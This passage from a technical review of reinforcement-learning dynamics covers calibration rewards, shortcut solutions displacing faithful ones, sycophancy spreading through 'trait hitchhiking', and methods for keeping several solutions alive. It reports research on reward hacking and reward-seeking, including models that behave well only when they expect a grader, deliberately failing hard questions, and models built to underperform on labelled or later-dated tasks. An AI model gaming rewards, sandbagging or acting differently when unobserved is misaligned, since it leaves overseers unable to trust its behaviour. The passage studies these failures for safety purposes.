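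Elsewhere, too, reinforcement learning may not be the only cause of worse calibration. In Tu and colleagues' comparison of 14-billion-parameter Qwen models, ECE was 0.598 for the ordinary instruction model, 0.692 for a version trained to imitate written reasoning, and 0.684 for a version trained by reinforcement learning. Supervised training on reasoning was enough to produce the increase, and it also reduced unanswered questions from 1,136 to 102.

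### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues' remedy, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q and subtracts a penalty for miscalibration:

reward = correct − (q − correct)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The penalty is the Brier score of the stated confidence.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average if right half the time | Average if right 90% of the time |
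|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 |

If an answer is right with probability p, the model earns the most on average by stating a confidence of q = p. For example, a model that is right 90% of the time does best by stating 0.9. Stating q = p earns p² on average, which rises with p, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

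On HotpotQA, RLCR had an ECE of 0.03, compared with 0.37 for RLVR, with nearly the same accuracy (62.1% for RLCR and 63.0% for RLVR). On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, less than half of RLVR's. Asking the RLVR model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. RLCR had an ECE of 0.09 even without that reasoning, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

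RLCR may reduce accuracy somewhat. In Ma and colleagues' mathematics experiments, it averaged 56.5%, while GRPO averaged 57.4% when the model had to state its confidence and 60.4% when it didn't. Their own method rewards the answer tokens and the confidence-statement tokens separately, so that training one doesn't interfere with the other. It reached 60.8% accuracy with an ECE of 0.128, slightly better than RLCR's 0.139.

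The size of the penalty matters too. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that some schemes make deliberate mistakes profitable. If the Brier penalty counts double, a model that reports its confidence honestly earns an average of

p − 2p(1 − p)

which is negative when p is below one half. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence near zero earns about 0, so on hard questions the model does better by failing on purpose. RLCR avoids this because p² is never negative.

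They tested the schemes on Qwen2.5-3B, again using HotpotQA with some of the evidence removed.

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Brier penalty alone | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Accuracy fell proportionally more on harder questions under the double penalty, as the theory predicts. The penalty reduced accuracy to almost zero on one mathematics dataset but barely changed it on another, even on problems that the model usually got wrong. A model therefore doesn't always learn to make a mistake that would increase its reward.

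A reward scheme that removes the incentive to fail can still reduce accuracy. One such scheme penalizes a wrong answer at 90% confidence by 1.40, compared with 0.81 under RLCR. On easy problems from the first mathematics dataset, accuracy was 33% with this scheme and 53% with a reward for correctness alone.

RLCR has a narrowing problem of its own. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports that when three models were asked to state their confidence on mathematics problems, fewer than 5% of responses gave a value below 50%. During RLCR training of Qwen3-8B, ECE fell but AUROC didn't improve, and the model kept using only a few confidence values.

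The softmax gradient that works against rare solutions also works against rare confidence values. A value that the model almost never writes gains very little probability, however accurate it would be. The model can lower its average error by shifting among its usual values without learning which answers are doubtful. This doesn't always happen. Damani and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.69 on HotpotQA after RLCR, up from 0.54 before training.

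Wang and colleagues address this by adding a supervised stage before reinforcement learning, with examples spread evenly over the confidence values. If a model solves a problem in 60% of 50 attempts, its right answers to that problem get a target confidence of 80% and its wrong ones 30%. This stage improved ECE and AUROC with five reinforcement-learning methods.

### Honest reports without more variety

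RLCR does not reward a model for keeping several solutions. If six colorings are all certain to be valid, each earns the full reward of 1 at 100% confidence, so the reward is again the same however the model divides its probability among them. If one answer is more likely to be right than the others, the model earns the highest expected reward by always giving that answer.

*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and variety after training Qwen3-8B with each reward. The tasks were patient descriptions that fit several diagnoses, HotpotQA questions with missing evidence, and programming problems. The table gives the ECE of stated confidence and the share of distinct answers among three samples.

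| Task | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR | Distinct answers, RLVR | Distinct answers, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.34 | 0.02 | 62% | 50% |
| HotpotQA | 0.48 | 0.13 | 59% | 62% |
| Programming | 0.56 | 0.53 | 70% | 71% |

RLCR's calibration reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on the diagnosis task, but it did not restore diversity. Answers became less varied on that task, and variety hardly changed on the other two.

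Puri and colleagues also trained the model to write three different answers in one response, each with its own confidence. The reward counts the correct answers and subtracts the average Brier penalty. This made the answers more varied, partly because the required format rules out repeats, but its effect on calibration was mixed. For the first answer in each response, ECE was 0.01 on diagnosis and 0.37 on programming, both better than with single-answer RLCR. However, the first diagnosis was correct only 43% of the time, compared with 55% for the single-answer model.

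On HotpotQA, the first answer's ECE was 0.31, much worse than the single-answer model's 0.13. The model's three confidences tended to add up to 100%, although the correct answer was among its three answers less than 30% of the time.

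## Unrewarded traits and safer solutions

A reward for correct answers doesn't depend on how confident a model says it is, or on much else about how it reached the answer. Suppose a coding agent has to speed up a slow sales report, and a program checks only that the totals are right and the report finishes in time. The agent could add an index to the database, or it could copy customer records into an unprotected file and read them from there. Both solutions pass the check and earn a reward of 1. If the agent happens to write the second solution more often early in training, the same feedback that makes a model converge on one graph coloring can make the agent converge on the careless solution.

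Two solutions can also contain the same code and differ only in motive. Researchers use "motive" to mean an internal feature that shapes a model's behavior across many situations, not a felt desire. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which motives the reward evaluates. Training can't reinforce a motive that produced none of the sampled answers.

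### A faithful solution and a shortcut

When two solutions earn the same reward, the more common one becomes even more common. Geodesic also worked through a case in which the less desirable solution earns more. In it, a model can attempt a task faithfully, take a shortcut that earns the reward without doing the task, or fail. Faithful attempts succeed on 80% of tasks, so they earn 0.8 on average. The shortcut always works and earns 1.0.

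The policy is again a single softmax, so each option's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage. Suppose the model starts with 15% faithful attempts, 5% shortcuts and 80% failures. The average reward is 0.17, which gives the faithful solution an advantage of 0.63 and the shortcut an advantage of 0.83. But the model samples the faithful solution three times as often, so the faithful solution's score rises at a rate of 0.095, compared with 0.042 for the shortcut.

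The next table follows this start under exact gradients. Training is the learning rate times the number of steps.

| Training | Faithful | Shortcut | Failure | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 5% | 80% | 0.17 |
| 20 | 84% | 10% | 6% | 0.77 |
| About 70 | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.88 |
| 100 | 10% | 89% | 1% | 0.97 |

The model learns the faithful solution first and then abandons it. While failures are common, both solutions earn far more than average, and the one the model tries more often gains more. The shortcut starts to catch up when failures are a little more than half as common as the shortcut. Once the average reward passes 0.8, a faithful attempt earns less than average, and training lowers its score.

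If both solutions start at 10%, the shortcut leads from the first step. If the faithful solution starts at 19% and the shortcut at 1%, the shortcut catches up only after more than 4,000 units of training, compared with about 70 in the table. A run of ordinary length could end long before that.

If two solutions earn the same reward, how common each is early in training can determine which one survives. But if a shortcut earns more reward than the faithful solution, then under exact gradients, starting out rare only delays the shortcut from taking over. A developer who sees faithful behavior halfway through training therefore can't assume that it will last.

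### How chance separates runs

Sampling makes the outcome less predictable. At the starting point in the table, about half of all groups of eight rollouts contain faithful attempts and no shortcuts. About one group in ten contains shortcuts and no faithful attempts, so the update favors the shortcut. A few such groups early in training can change which solution the model learns first.

Geodesic simulated this with small groups and large steps. Some starting policies each led to widely different final policies. Even starting policies that were safe after the same amount of training with exact gradients sometimes ended at the shortcut because a few early samples happened to contain it. A developer who wants high confidence in the faithful solution therefore needs a more favorable starting policy than the exact calculation suggests.

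Geodesic's caution about toy models applies here too. These models have only three actions and one task, and their exact dynamics depend on the softmax over actions. Geodesic proposes experiments on language models that would come closer to real training. One would teach a model to call software bugs "goblins" in its reasoning, vary how often it does so before training, and check whether the habit persists when the reward doesn't depend on it.

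In a small experiment on a language model, training runs diverged. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained Qwen3.5-2B 60 times with GRPO, using the same starting model and the same prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model rated itself from 0 to 9, and the rating became the reward. The untrained model always identified itself as Qwen3.5. The trained models' identities included Llama-3 and the Guardian Angel of China, and many models claimed to have feelings.

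Zhong used two wordings for the rating question, with 30 runs each, so wording can't explain the differences within each set of 30. But the model's own ratings can change during training, which gives early chance differences a second way to grow. The experiment is good evidence that chance can shape a model's persona when its own ratings are the reward, but weak evidence that runs with checked answers would diverge as much.

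### Motives that look alike in training

Geodesic extends its model from actions to motives. The model completes the training tasks equally often with an aligned or a misaligned motive, and usually fails with an ineffective one. A motive's reward is the average reward of the actions it leads to, so the aligned and misaligned motives are rewarded equally. The mathematics is then the same as for two equally rewarded solutions, and whichever motive starts ahead comes to dominate. Geodesic's runs look the same on the training tasks and differ only on new tasks, where the model does well if the aligned motive started ahead.

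Barzdukas and colleagues built mixtures of this kind into real language models. They put one of two labels, "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B", in front of each of 375 multiple-choice questions. Then they trained Gemma 3 1B to imitate two characters. Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the reverse. After this supervised stage, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob the other half.

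They then applied reinforcement learning only to questions with label A, rewarding correct answers but not the use of either name. The model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% under label A and fell from 40% to zero under label B, although the questions were the same. Training under label B selected Bob and produced the opposite result. The pattern held in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. It also held when the characters differed in the language of their reasoning, English or Chinese, instead of their names.

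The loss under label B is therefore not a loss of knowledge. The reward selected a whole character, including behavior it never tested. But Alice earned more reward than Bob on the training questions, so the experiment doesn't show that the character that is more frequent early on wins when both are equally rewarded. The evidence for that claim is still the proofs and the toy models.

In another version, Barzdukas and colleagues marked tasks with years from 2024 to 2027. Training on the 2025 tasks improved the model on those tasks, but it still underperformed on the 2026 and 2027 tasks. Further training on the 2026 tasks didn't improve its performance on the 2027 tasks. A developer who kept retraining such a model on its latest failures would always be a year behind. The researchers designed this behavior into the model, so the result shows that the failure is possible but gives little evidence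 of how often it arises by itself.

Frequency is probably not the only influence on which motive a model learns. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents on more than 100 sequences of tasks and observed them in over 250 unfamiliar environments. They identify salient features as a driver of how the agents generalized. A goal that involves something easy to notice may therefore have an advantage, even if the agent seldom pursued it at first.

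### Traits that travel with rewarded answers

A reward can also spread a trait that it doesn't target because the trait tends to appear in answers that training reinforces. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, call this trait hitchhiking and describe it with the Price equation, which George Price introduced in 1970 for changes in gene frequency. Let s be the amount of a trait in an answer and T its average over all answers. Let ω be an answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. If the update doesn't change how much of the trait each answer has, then

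ΔT = Cov(ω, s)

The covariance is positive when answers with the trait gain more probability than answers without it. For example, suppose a model's answers divide as follows before an update:

| | With the trait | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 20% |
| Wrong | 10% | 50% |

Suppose a trait appears in 30% of a model's answers, with 20% of all answers being correct and having the trait and 10% being wrong and having it. If an update multiplies the probability of every correct answer by 1.3 and that of every wrong answer by 0.8, the trait's frequency rises to 0.2 × 1.3 + 0.1 × 0.8, or 34%, although the reward depended only on correctness.

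A trait can also spread because the answers that have it are already common. In the earlier example of two correct answers with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2, an exact gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 multiplies the first probability by 1.021 and the second by 1.016. A trait found only in the first answer therefore spreads faster than one found only in the second, even though both answers earn the same reward. The Price equation also covers this case because it uses the actual change in each answer's probability, whatever caused it.

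Soubki and colleagues tested the equation on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on arithmetic questions with four options and added a hint to each, such as "Another person suggested D." The reward depended only on whether the model answered correctly. The hint was right 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on the run. They then gave the trained models 512 questions with wrong hints and checked whether changing the hint changed the answer.

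After 100 updates, the models whose training hints were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint. Those whose hints were right 10% or 25% of the time ignored them, as did the models trained without hints. The split makes sense because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so only hints that do better than that help a model that can't do the arithmetic.

This result is more like the shortcut than like a trait with no effect on reward. Hints weren't part of the reward, but following them earned more than guessing and much less than doing the arithmetic. When hints are right half the time, a model that follows all of them earns about 0.5, so training had strengthened a strategy that was easy to find but earned only half the available reward.

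The Price equation's estimates ended within 0.033 of the measured changes in hint-following. In another experiment, estimated and measured changes in the internal features of Qwen3.5-2B had a correlation of 0.98 over 20 updates on school mathematics problems. The equation is true by definition, so the comparison mainly tests whether Soubki and colleagues could estimate its terms from a limited number of samples. They acknowledge that it accounts for changes between two checkpoints and doesn't forecast later ones. A developer can use it to detect that an unwanted trait is spreading, but only if they measure that trait.

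### Why varied training can favor reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines which training pressures make a trait more common. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, measures those pressures so that developers can change the one responsible for the trait. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

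Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model hacks a reward when it earns a high score through actions that its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will score well and acts accordingly. For example, it may notice that it could write the expected test results directly into a program, predict that a grader would catch this, and solve the task properly. Meinke, one of the framework's authors, warns that such a model may stop behaving well when it expects the grader to be absent or easy to fool.

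A simple calculation shows why variety might help such a strategy. Suppose training covers n environments equally. Each has its own useful habit, with probability p, and a general strategy has probability q everywhere. Both earn the same reward, and all environments share the general strategy's score. A particular habit gains only when training visits its environment, which is 1/n of the time, while the general strategy gains in all of them. The general strategy's score therefore rises faster when

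q > p/n

A rare general strategy can overtake a more common habit if the training is varied enough. If the habit starts at 10% and the general strategy at 1%, the habit's score rises ten times as fast when training uses one environment. With ten environments the two scores rise equally fast, and with a hundred the general strategy's score rises ten times as fast.

*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion in its own toy model. Even when reward-seeking starts out less probable, enough additional variety can make it dominant. The boundary between the conditions where it becomes dominant and those where it doesn't is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot. A reader pointed out in a comment on the paper that this requires updates to transfer from one environment to another. If nothing transfers, a general strategy has to win in each environment separately, and having more environments doesn't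 help it.

This suggests that variety in training may not always be protective. Varied tasks make it harder for a trick that works in one environment to spread, and a wider range of prompts may prevent the kind of failure that Barzdukas and colleagues created. But a model can train on thousands of different tasks and still end up with a single strategy for all of them.

The winning strategy in this calculation could also be a good one, since a sincere effort to do what the user wants can work across environments too. Reward-seeking has an advantage over it wherever the reward departs from what the user wants, as in the shortcut example. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of motives that training can favor, and suggests that some training techniques may make aligned motives nearly as successful. So the case against varied training depends on how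 often the rewards are wrong.

Experiments on whether reinforcement learning increases reward-seeking have had conflicting results. Apollo Research and OpenAI took versions of the model o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another. Later versions more often chose what the grader favored. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to the open model Olmo 3, before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. This second result limits how far we can generalize the first but doesn't refute it, because the two models differ in many ways. Neither experiment compared varied training with narrow training, so neither tests the prediction about variety.

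### Choosing a safe answer after training

If a model still produces a variety of solutions after training, a developer can sample several answers, discard the unsafe ones and use one of the rest. However good the filter is, this works only if at least one of the sampled answers is safe. If 20% of the model's answers are safe, the chance that eight samples include a safe one is 83%. If training has reduced that share to 0.5%, the chance is only 4%.

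Lochab and colleagues make a related argument with a robustness theorem that favors splitting probability evenly among correct answers. If a policy divides its probability equally among four correct solutions and a new rule excludes one of them, 75% of the probability remains on permitted solutions. A policy with only one solution keeps all of its probability unless the rule excludes that solution, in which case it keeps none. In the worst case, the rule excludes the solution with the largest share, and an even split makes that share as small as possible.

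The even policy does better in the worst case but no better on average. If the rule is equally likely to exclude any of the four solutions, the policy with one solution has a 75% chance of keeping everything and a 25% chance of losing everything, so it keeps 75% on average, the same as the even policy. But if its one solution is excluded, it will never find a permitted one by resampling, whereas the even policy needs only 1.33 attempts on average.

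When developers already know which behavior is safe, they often want the model to concentrate on it. For example, they want it to protect customer data in every answer. An even split gives every solution that passes the check the same probability, whether or not it is safe. If three of the four ways to speed up the sales report protect the records and one exposes them, an even policy exposes them in 25% of its answers, while a policy that has settled on a safe solution never does.

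Variety also makes it more likely that at least one answer is harmful. If 1% of a model's answers are harmful, a batch of 100 contains at least one harmful answer 63% of the time. A filter reduces this risk only to the extent that it can detect harmful answers. Suppose it accepts every safe solution to the report problem but misses 10% of the unsafe ones. With the even policy, about 3% of the accepted answers are unsafe. If the model had instead settled on one solution, the accepted answers would be all safe or all unsafe, depending on that solution.

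These aims conflict less if we separate the safe behavior from the method. A model can protect the records every time and still vary how it speeds up the report, with an index in one answer and a shorter query in another. But a reward for speed and correct totals doesn't distinguish variation in method from variation in whether the model protects the records. Someone has to add record protection to the reward or the filter, which requires knowing in advance that it matters. Variety is most useful for risks nobody has thought of yet, because a developer who discovers one later may still have another solution to choose.

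### How direct the evidence is

There is only limited evidence that reinforcement training leaves language models with fewer safe alternatives. d'Aliberti and colleagues found large losses of variety in colorings, calculations and snacks, but these don't show a loss of safer options. One valid coloring, for example, is as safe as another. Their results make it plausible, but don't establish, that safer solutions disappear in the same way.

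Two of the experiments in this section come closer, each in an artificial setting. After training with hints that were right at least half the time, Soubki and colleagues' small model rarely contradicted a wrong hint. In the experiment with Alice and Bob, helpful answers under the untrained label disappeared. In both cases, the reward favored the strategy that displaced the better behavior, so neither experiment shows a safe solution losing to an unsafe one that earned the same reward.

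A direct test would use realistic tasks where several solutions pass the check but only some are safe. Researchers would measure how often a model produces each safe solution before and after training, and how often a practical number of samples includes at least one. They would have to repeat the training several times, because they can't tell from a single run whether a change is systematic or due to chance in early sampling. They would also need to give the trained model the opening of a safe solution and see whether it can finish it. In Countdown, Zhou and Li found that a model could often finish openings it had stopped using. If the same is true of safer solutions, a developer might be able to recover them with a prompt even when ordinary sampling never produces them.

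## Methods for preserving several solutions

Prompting a trained model doesn't always recover a solution it has stopped using, so most researchers try to keep training from eliminating the solution. They can change how much weight an update gives to common answers, or change which answers or problems the model trains on. They can also blend the trained model's parameters with those of an earlier checkpoint. Calibration rewards and reference resets serve other purposes, and neither favors an even split among correct solutions.

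We can compare several of these methods on one example. A model gives a common correct solution 40% of the time, a rare correct solution 10% and wrong answers 50%. In a typical group of ten rollouts, these appear four times, once and five times, respectively. Without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, each correct rollout has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5, so the common solution gets +2.0 in total and the rare one +0.5. In a single softmax, these totals determine how fast the solutions' scores rise, so the common solution becomes even more likely relative to the rare one.

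### Why a general entropy bonus is a blunt tool

A standard remedy adds the policy's entropy H, times a coefficient c, to the reward. In a softmax, this bonus changes an answer's score at the rate

c × π(y) × [log(1/π(y)) − H]

The logarithm measures how surprising the answer is, and H is the average surprise. The bonus therefore raises the score of every answer that is more surprising than average, right or wrong. Suppose the wrong half of the example is 50 answers, each with a probability of 1%. The average surprise is then 2.90, compared with 2.30 for the rare correct solution and 4.61 for each wrong answer. The bonus lowers the scores of both correct solutions and raises the scores of all 50 wrong answers.

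The best policy under the bonus gives each answer a probability proportional to e^(r/c), where r is the answer's reward and c is the bonus coefficient. With two correct answers and 1,000 wrong ones, that policy is wrong 77% of the time at c = 0.2 and 2% of the time at c = 0.1. Because every wrong answer keeps some probability, the policy only approaches an even split among correct answers as c approaches zero. Lochab and colleagues incorrectly state that the even split is the exact optimum once c is small enough. They also find that, in practice, results depend heavily on c.

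Increasing entropy also doesn't necessarily produce more solutions, since a model can vary its wording and still converge on one approach. Lochab and colleagues measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct answer that were absent from the model's other correct answers. This share averaged 0.182 after GRPO and 0.154 after GRPO with an entropy bonus, so correct answers were slightly more alike with the bonus.

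### Changing the weight of common answers

Inverse probability scaling, from Sinha and colleagues, divides each reward by the answer's share of its group:

scaled reward = r / max(share, ε)

The floor ε limits how large the scaled reward can get. In the group of ten, each common rollout now receives 1/0.4 = 2.5 and the rare one receives 1/0.1 = 10. Both solutions receive 10 in total, so the common one no longer benefits from being sampled more often. GRPO then subtracts the mean scaled reward, 2, from every rollout. This removes 8 from the common solution's four rollouts and 2 from the rare one, leaving totals of +2.0 and +8.0. The gap in frequency narrows until the two are equally common.

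The average scaled reward, which Sinha and colleagues present as a new objective, is the same for every policy that gives each correct solution some probability. The effect comes from treating the scaling as a constant when computing the gradient. The resulting update raises the average log-probability of the correct solutions, which is highest when they are equally likely.

Estimating shares from a small group adds noise, especially for rare answers. The rare solution is missing from about 35% of groups of ten and gets no reward from them. When it appears, its rollouts earn 10 in total, whether there is one or three. In the example, its single rollout has 16 times the advantage of a common one. The correction also weakens as a solution becomes rarer. We calculate that with groups of 16, no floor and 50% accuracy, the common solution still gains ground on average once the rare one falls below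 about 3%.

Sinha and colleagues tested their method, IPS-GRPO, on HypoSpace, a benchmark whose problems have a known set of valid hypotheses. The share of these that the trained model found rose from 16% to 44% in causal inference, from 32% to 90% in reconstructing block structures, and from 10% to 61% in a logic task. The causal result varied a lot with the settings. With ε = 0.2, the share was 44% for groups of 16 but only 26% for groups of 32. Sinha and colleagues report that performance matched or exceeded the baselines, but this measure mixes accuracy with variety, so it doesn't show separately whether pass@1 fell.

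When rewards are graded, the method lowers the average reward by design. Two answers that earn 1 and 0.5 end with probabilities of two-thirds and one-third, for an average reward of 0.83 instead of 1. The method also needs a program that can tell solutions apart. In the grid with two equally rewarded endpoints, the method preserved both endpoints but only a few paths to each.

**UCPO**, the method of Lochab and colleagues, adds a penalty for uneven shares among correct answers:

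log Z − τ × KL(u ‖ q)

Z is the total probability of a correct answer, q the distribution among correct answers, and u the even split. In training, UCPO redistributes the advantage that GRPO gives to the n correct rollouts in a group. Rollout i gets the fraction

w_i = (1 − τ)/n + τ × v_i / Σ v_j, where v_i = 1/π(y_i)

At τ = 0 this is GRPO. At τ = 1, the four common rollouts in the example get one-eighth each and the rare one gets half.

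An even split is the objective's only optimum, but the sampled update pushes toward it less than one would expect from the objective. If the wrong rollouts keep their usual advantages, both solutions get +1.25 at τ = 1, so their scores rise together and the ratio stays at 4 to 1. At smaller values of τ, the common solution's lead still grows, but more slowly. UCPO also compares the probabilities of texts rather than solution modes, so a rare wording of the common solution gets the same help as a rare solution.

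**Differential smoothing**, from Gai and colleagues, subtracts γ_p log π(y) from the advantage of a correct rollout and adds γ_n log π(y) to that of a wrong one. Because log-probabilities are negative, this raises the advantage of correct rollouts and lowers that of wrong ones, with larger changes for less likely rollouts. Unlike an entropy bonus, it does not reward rare errors.

If the KL penalty has strength β and the bonus uses the base model's probabilities, the best policy gives each correct answer a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power 1 − γ_p/β. A 4-to-1 ratio between two correct answers becomes 2 to 1 when γ_p is half of β, and 1 to 1 when γ_p equals β.

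On mathematics benchmarks, Gai and colleagues report that differential smoothing outperforms GRPO by 0.2 to 2.9 points in pass@1 and 0.5 to 6.7 points in pass@64. In a comparison with 8,192 samples per problem, differential smoothing scored 1.6 points above the base model, while GRPO scored 3.8 points below it.

**F-GRPO** reduces the weight of easy prompts. As *F-GRPO* (2026) defines it, the method multiplies every advantage in a group by

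(1 − share of correct rollouts)^γ

At γ = 1, the factor halves the advantages in the example and cuts those in a group with seven of eight correct to one-eighth of their size. In a single softmax with exact gradients, both this factor and GRPO's division by the standard deviation change the speed of training but not the split between solutions at a given accuracy. Any benefit must therefore come from sampling effects or from the reduced influence of easy prompts on other problems.

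*F-GRPO* also explains why the group size matters. An update does the most harm to a rare solution when the group contains both right and wrong answers but not that solution. For a solution with probability s on a prompt with accuracy p, the chance of this in a group of N is

(1 − s)^N − (p − s)^N − (1 − p)^N

Small groups often produce no update, and large ones are more likely to include the rare solution, so medium-sized groups are the most dangerous because they are the most likely to produce an update without including it. The next table gives this chance for s = 1% and p = 50%, alongside measured averages over mathematics benchmarks for Qwen2.5-7B.

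| Training | Chance of an update that misses the rare solution | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, groups of 2 | 49% | 36.2% | 75.0% |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 92% | 37.3% | 64.1% |
| GRPO, groups of 32 | 72% | 39.2% | 70.1% |
| F-GRPO, groups of 8 | 92% | 38.6% | 70.3% |

F-GRPO matched the pass@256 obtained with groups four times as large. An ordinary KL penalty gave a slightly higher pass@256 (72.0%) but a lower pass@1 (37.2%).

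The four rules affect the example as follows:

| Rule | Common solution | Rare solution | Ratio between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO without division | +2.0 | +0.5 | Grows |
| F-GRPO, γ = 1 | +1.0 | +0.25 | Grows half as fast |
| UCPO, τ = 1 | +1.25 | +1.25 | Stays the same |
| Inverse probability scaling | +2.0 | +8.0 | Shrinks |

### How UCPO and F-GRPO compare in the same tests

Lochab and colleagues trained three models with each method, including two that DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Each cell shows pass@1 and pass@64, averaged over five mathematics benchmarks.

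| Model | GRPO | Entropy bonus | F-GRPO | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-distilled, 1.5B | 41.8% / 74.8% | 41.6% / 75.0% | 39.1% / 77.4% | 39.7% / 78.3% |
| R1-distilled, 7B | 47.4% / 79.7% | 48.0% / 81.7% | 46.7% / 81.2% | 47.6% / 83.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1% / 68.4% | 31.4% / 69.0% | 31.8% / 71.6% | 33.9% / 73.2% |

This outside test of F-GRPO confirms that it improves results over many attempts, but not the claim that it does so without lowering pass@1. Average pass@1 fell on all three models, including Qwen2.5-7B, where the original experiment had found an increase.

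UCPO had the best pass@64 on every model, and its pass@1 ranged from 2.0 points below GRPO's to 0.2 above. Its headline result is a gain of up to 10 points in pass@64 on AIME24, the 2024 edition of the American competition. The distilled 7B model made that gain, improving from 70% to 80%, which is three more problems on a test of only 30. A different bonus, which adds an entropy term to the advantages, also reached 80%. On Qwen2.5-7B, UCPO gained 13.3 points, from 43.3% to 56.7%, but the entropy bonus reached 60%.

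### Changing what the model practises

Reweighting can't help a solution that no rollout contains. Song and colleagues therefore reward the model for trying final answers it has seldom given. If the model has given answer *a* to a question N times during training, the bonus is

c × min(1, 1/√N)

A bonus for answers the model had rarely given helped it solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve test results. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus made the model revisit wrong answers it had no reason to try again. Subtracting 0.5 from the bonus before multiplying by the coefficient c worked better. An answer then earns a bonus until the model has given it four times and a penalty after that. If every answer in a group is correct, the method drops the bonus term so that it doesn't penalize the model for solving the question.

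A second version penalizes repetition only within the current group of rollouts. If five of eight rollouts give the same answer, each of the five receives a penalty of c × 4/8, while a rollout with a unique answer receives none.

On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, both versions beat GRPO at nearly every k from 1 to 32. Late in training, the repetition penalty kept more of the gain at large k. In groups of eight, it raised the number of distinct answers to unsolved questions from 4.8 to 5.4 but left the number for solved questions at 2.3. These questions have one correct final answer, so the method widens the search for that answer without preserving different ways to reach it.

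**Mode replay**, from d'Aliberti and colleagues, removes the need to find a solution twice. The first time a rollout contains a new correct solution mode, the method stores that rollout in a buffer for the prompt. Later rollouts with the same mode don't change the buffer. Training then adds the loss

L = −(1/|B|) Σ_c log π(e_c) / |e_c|

where B is the buffer, e_c the stored example of mode c, and |e_c| its length in tokens. Every stored mode counts equally, however often the model now produces it. If both solutions in the example are in the buffer and each is a single token, replay raises their scores at rates of 0.1 and 0.4. These are the same proportions as under inverse probability scaling, but the rare solution no longer has to appear in the current group. Each visit to a prompt costs an extra update on up to 16 stored examples but needs no extra rollouts.

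d'Aliberti and colleagues added replay to Dr. GRPO and to MaxRL, and call the MaxRL version Re:Max. Averaged over the five ModeBench tasks, replay raised both pass@8 and mode diversity in models with 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters. They compared it with eight alternatives only on the smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, at the easiest level and with five runs each. Both replay versions beat all eight on both averages. Re:Max's pass@8 was 90% higher than Dr. GRPO's, with 1.9 times as many effective modes.

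The alternatives included UCPO and GAPO, which rewards a group of answers as a whole. Their gains were limited to particular tasks. GAPO, for example, nearly tripled the effective number of modes in PantryPlan. This is an independent test of UCPO, but the conditions suit it badly because UCPO can only redistribute advantage among correct rollouts in the same group, and a model this small rarely produces several in one group.

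Much of replay's gain in accuracy probably comes from the extra training on verified answers rather than from variety. Training on each mode in proportion to how often the model had found it was about as accurate overall as training on all modes equally. But it preserved less variety, with about 0.6 fewer modes per problem in graph coloring, so the equal weighting seems to account for the extra diversity.

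Replay preserves only solutions the model has already found. On second-level coloring problems, it raised the effective number of modes from 1.04 to 1.55 under Dr. GRPO, which is still close to a single coloring. On Python and PantryPlan, where the original model already gave varied answers, a KL penalty toward that model did better than replay.

The preserved solutions were useful when the task changed. d'Aliberti and colleagues generated eight answers to a problem, removed an option such as a color or an ingredient, and checked the answers again. Models trained with replay were more likely to have a valid answer left.

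### Changing which problems the model trains on

Bayesian Boundary Gating, from Chen and colleagues, goes further than F-GRPO and skips easy problems entirely. It estimates how much a small rise in a problem's success rate would still improve pass@k. If m of n rollouts are correct and every success rate was equally likely beforehand, the expected improvement is proportional to

u(m) = k × Π (n − m + j)/(n + 1 + j), for j from 1 to k − 1

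In the main experiments, n is 8 and k is 16. A problem with no correct rollouts gets a weight of 6.0, and problems with one, two and three correct rollouts get weights of 2.1, 0.66 and 0.19. The method skips problems with four or more correct rollouts because their weight falls below 1% of the total.

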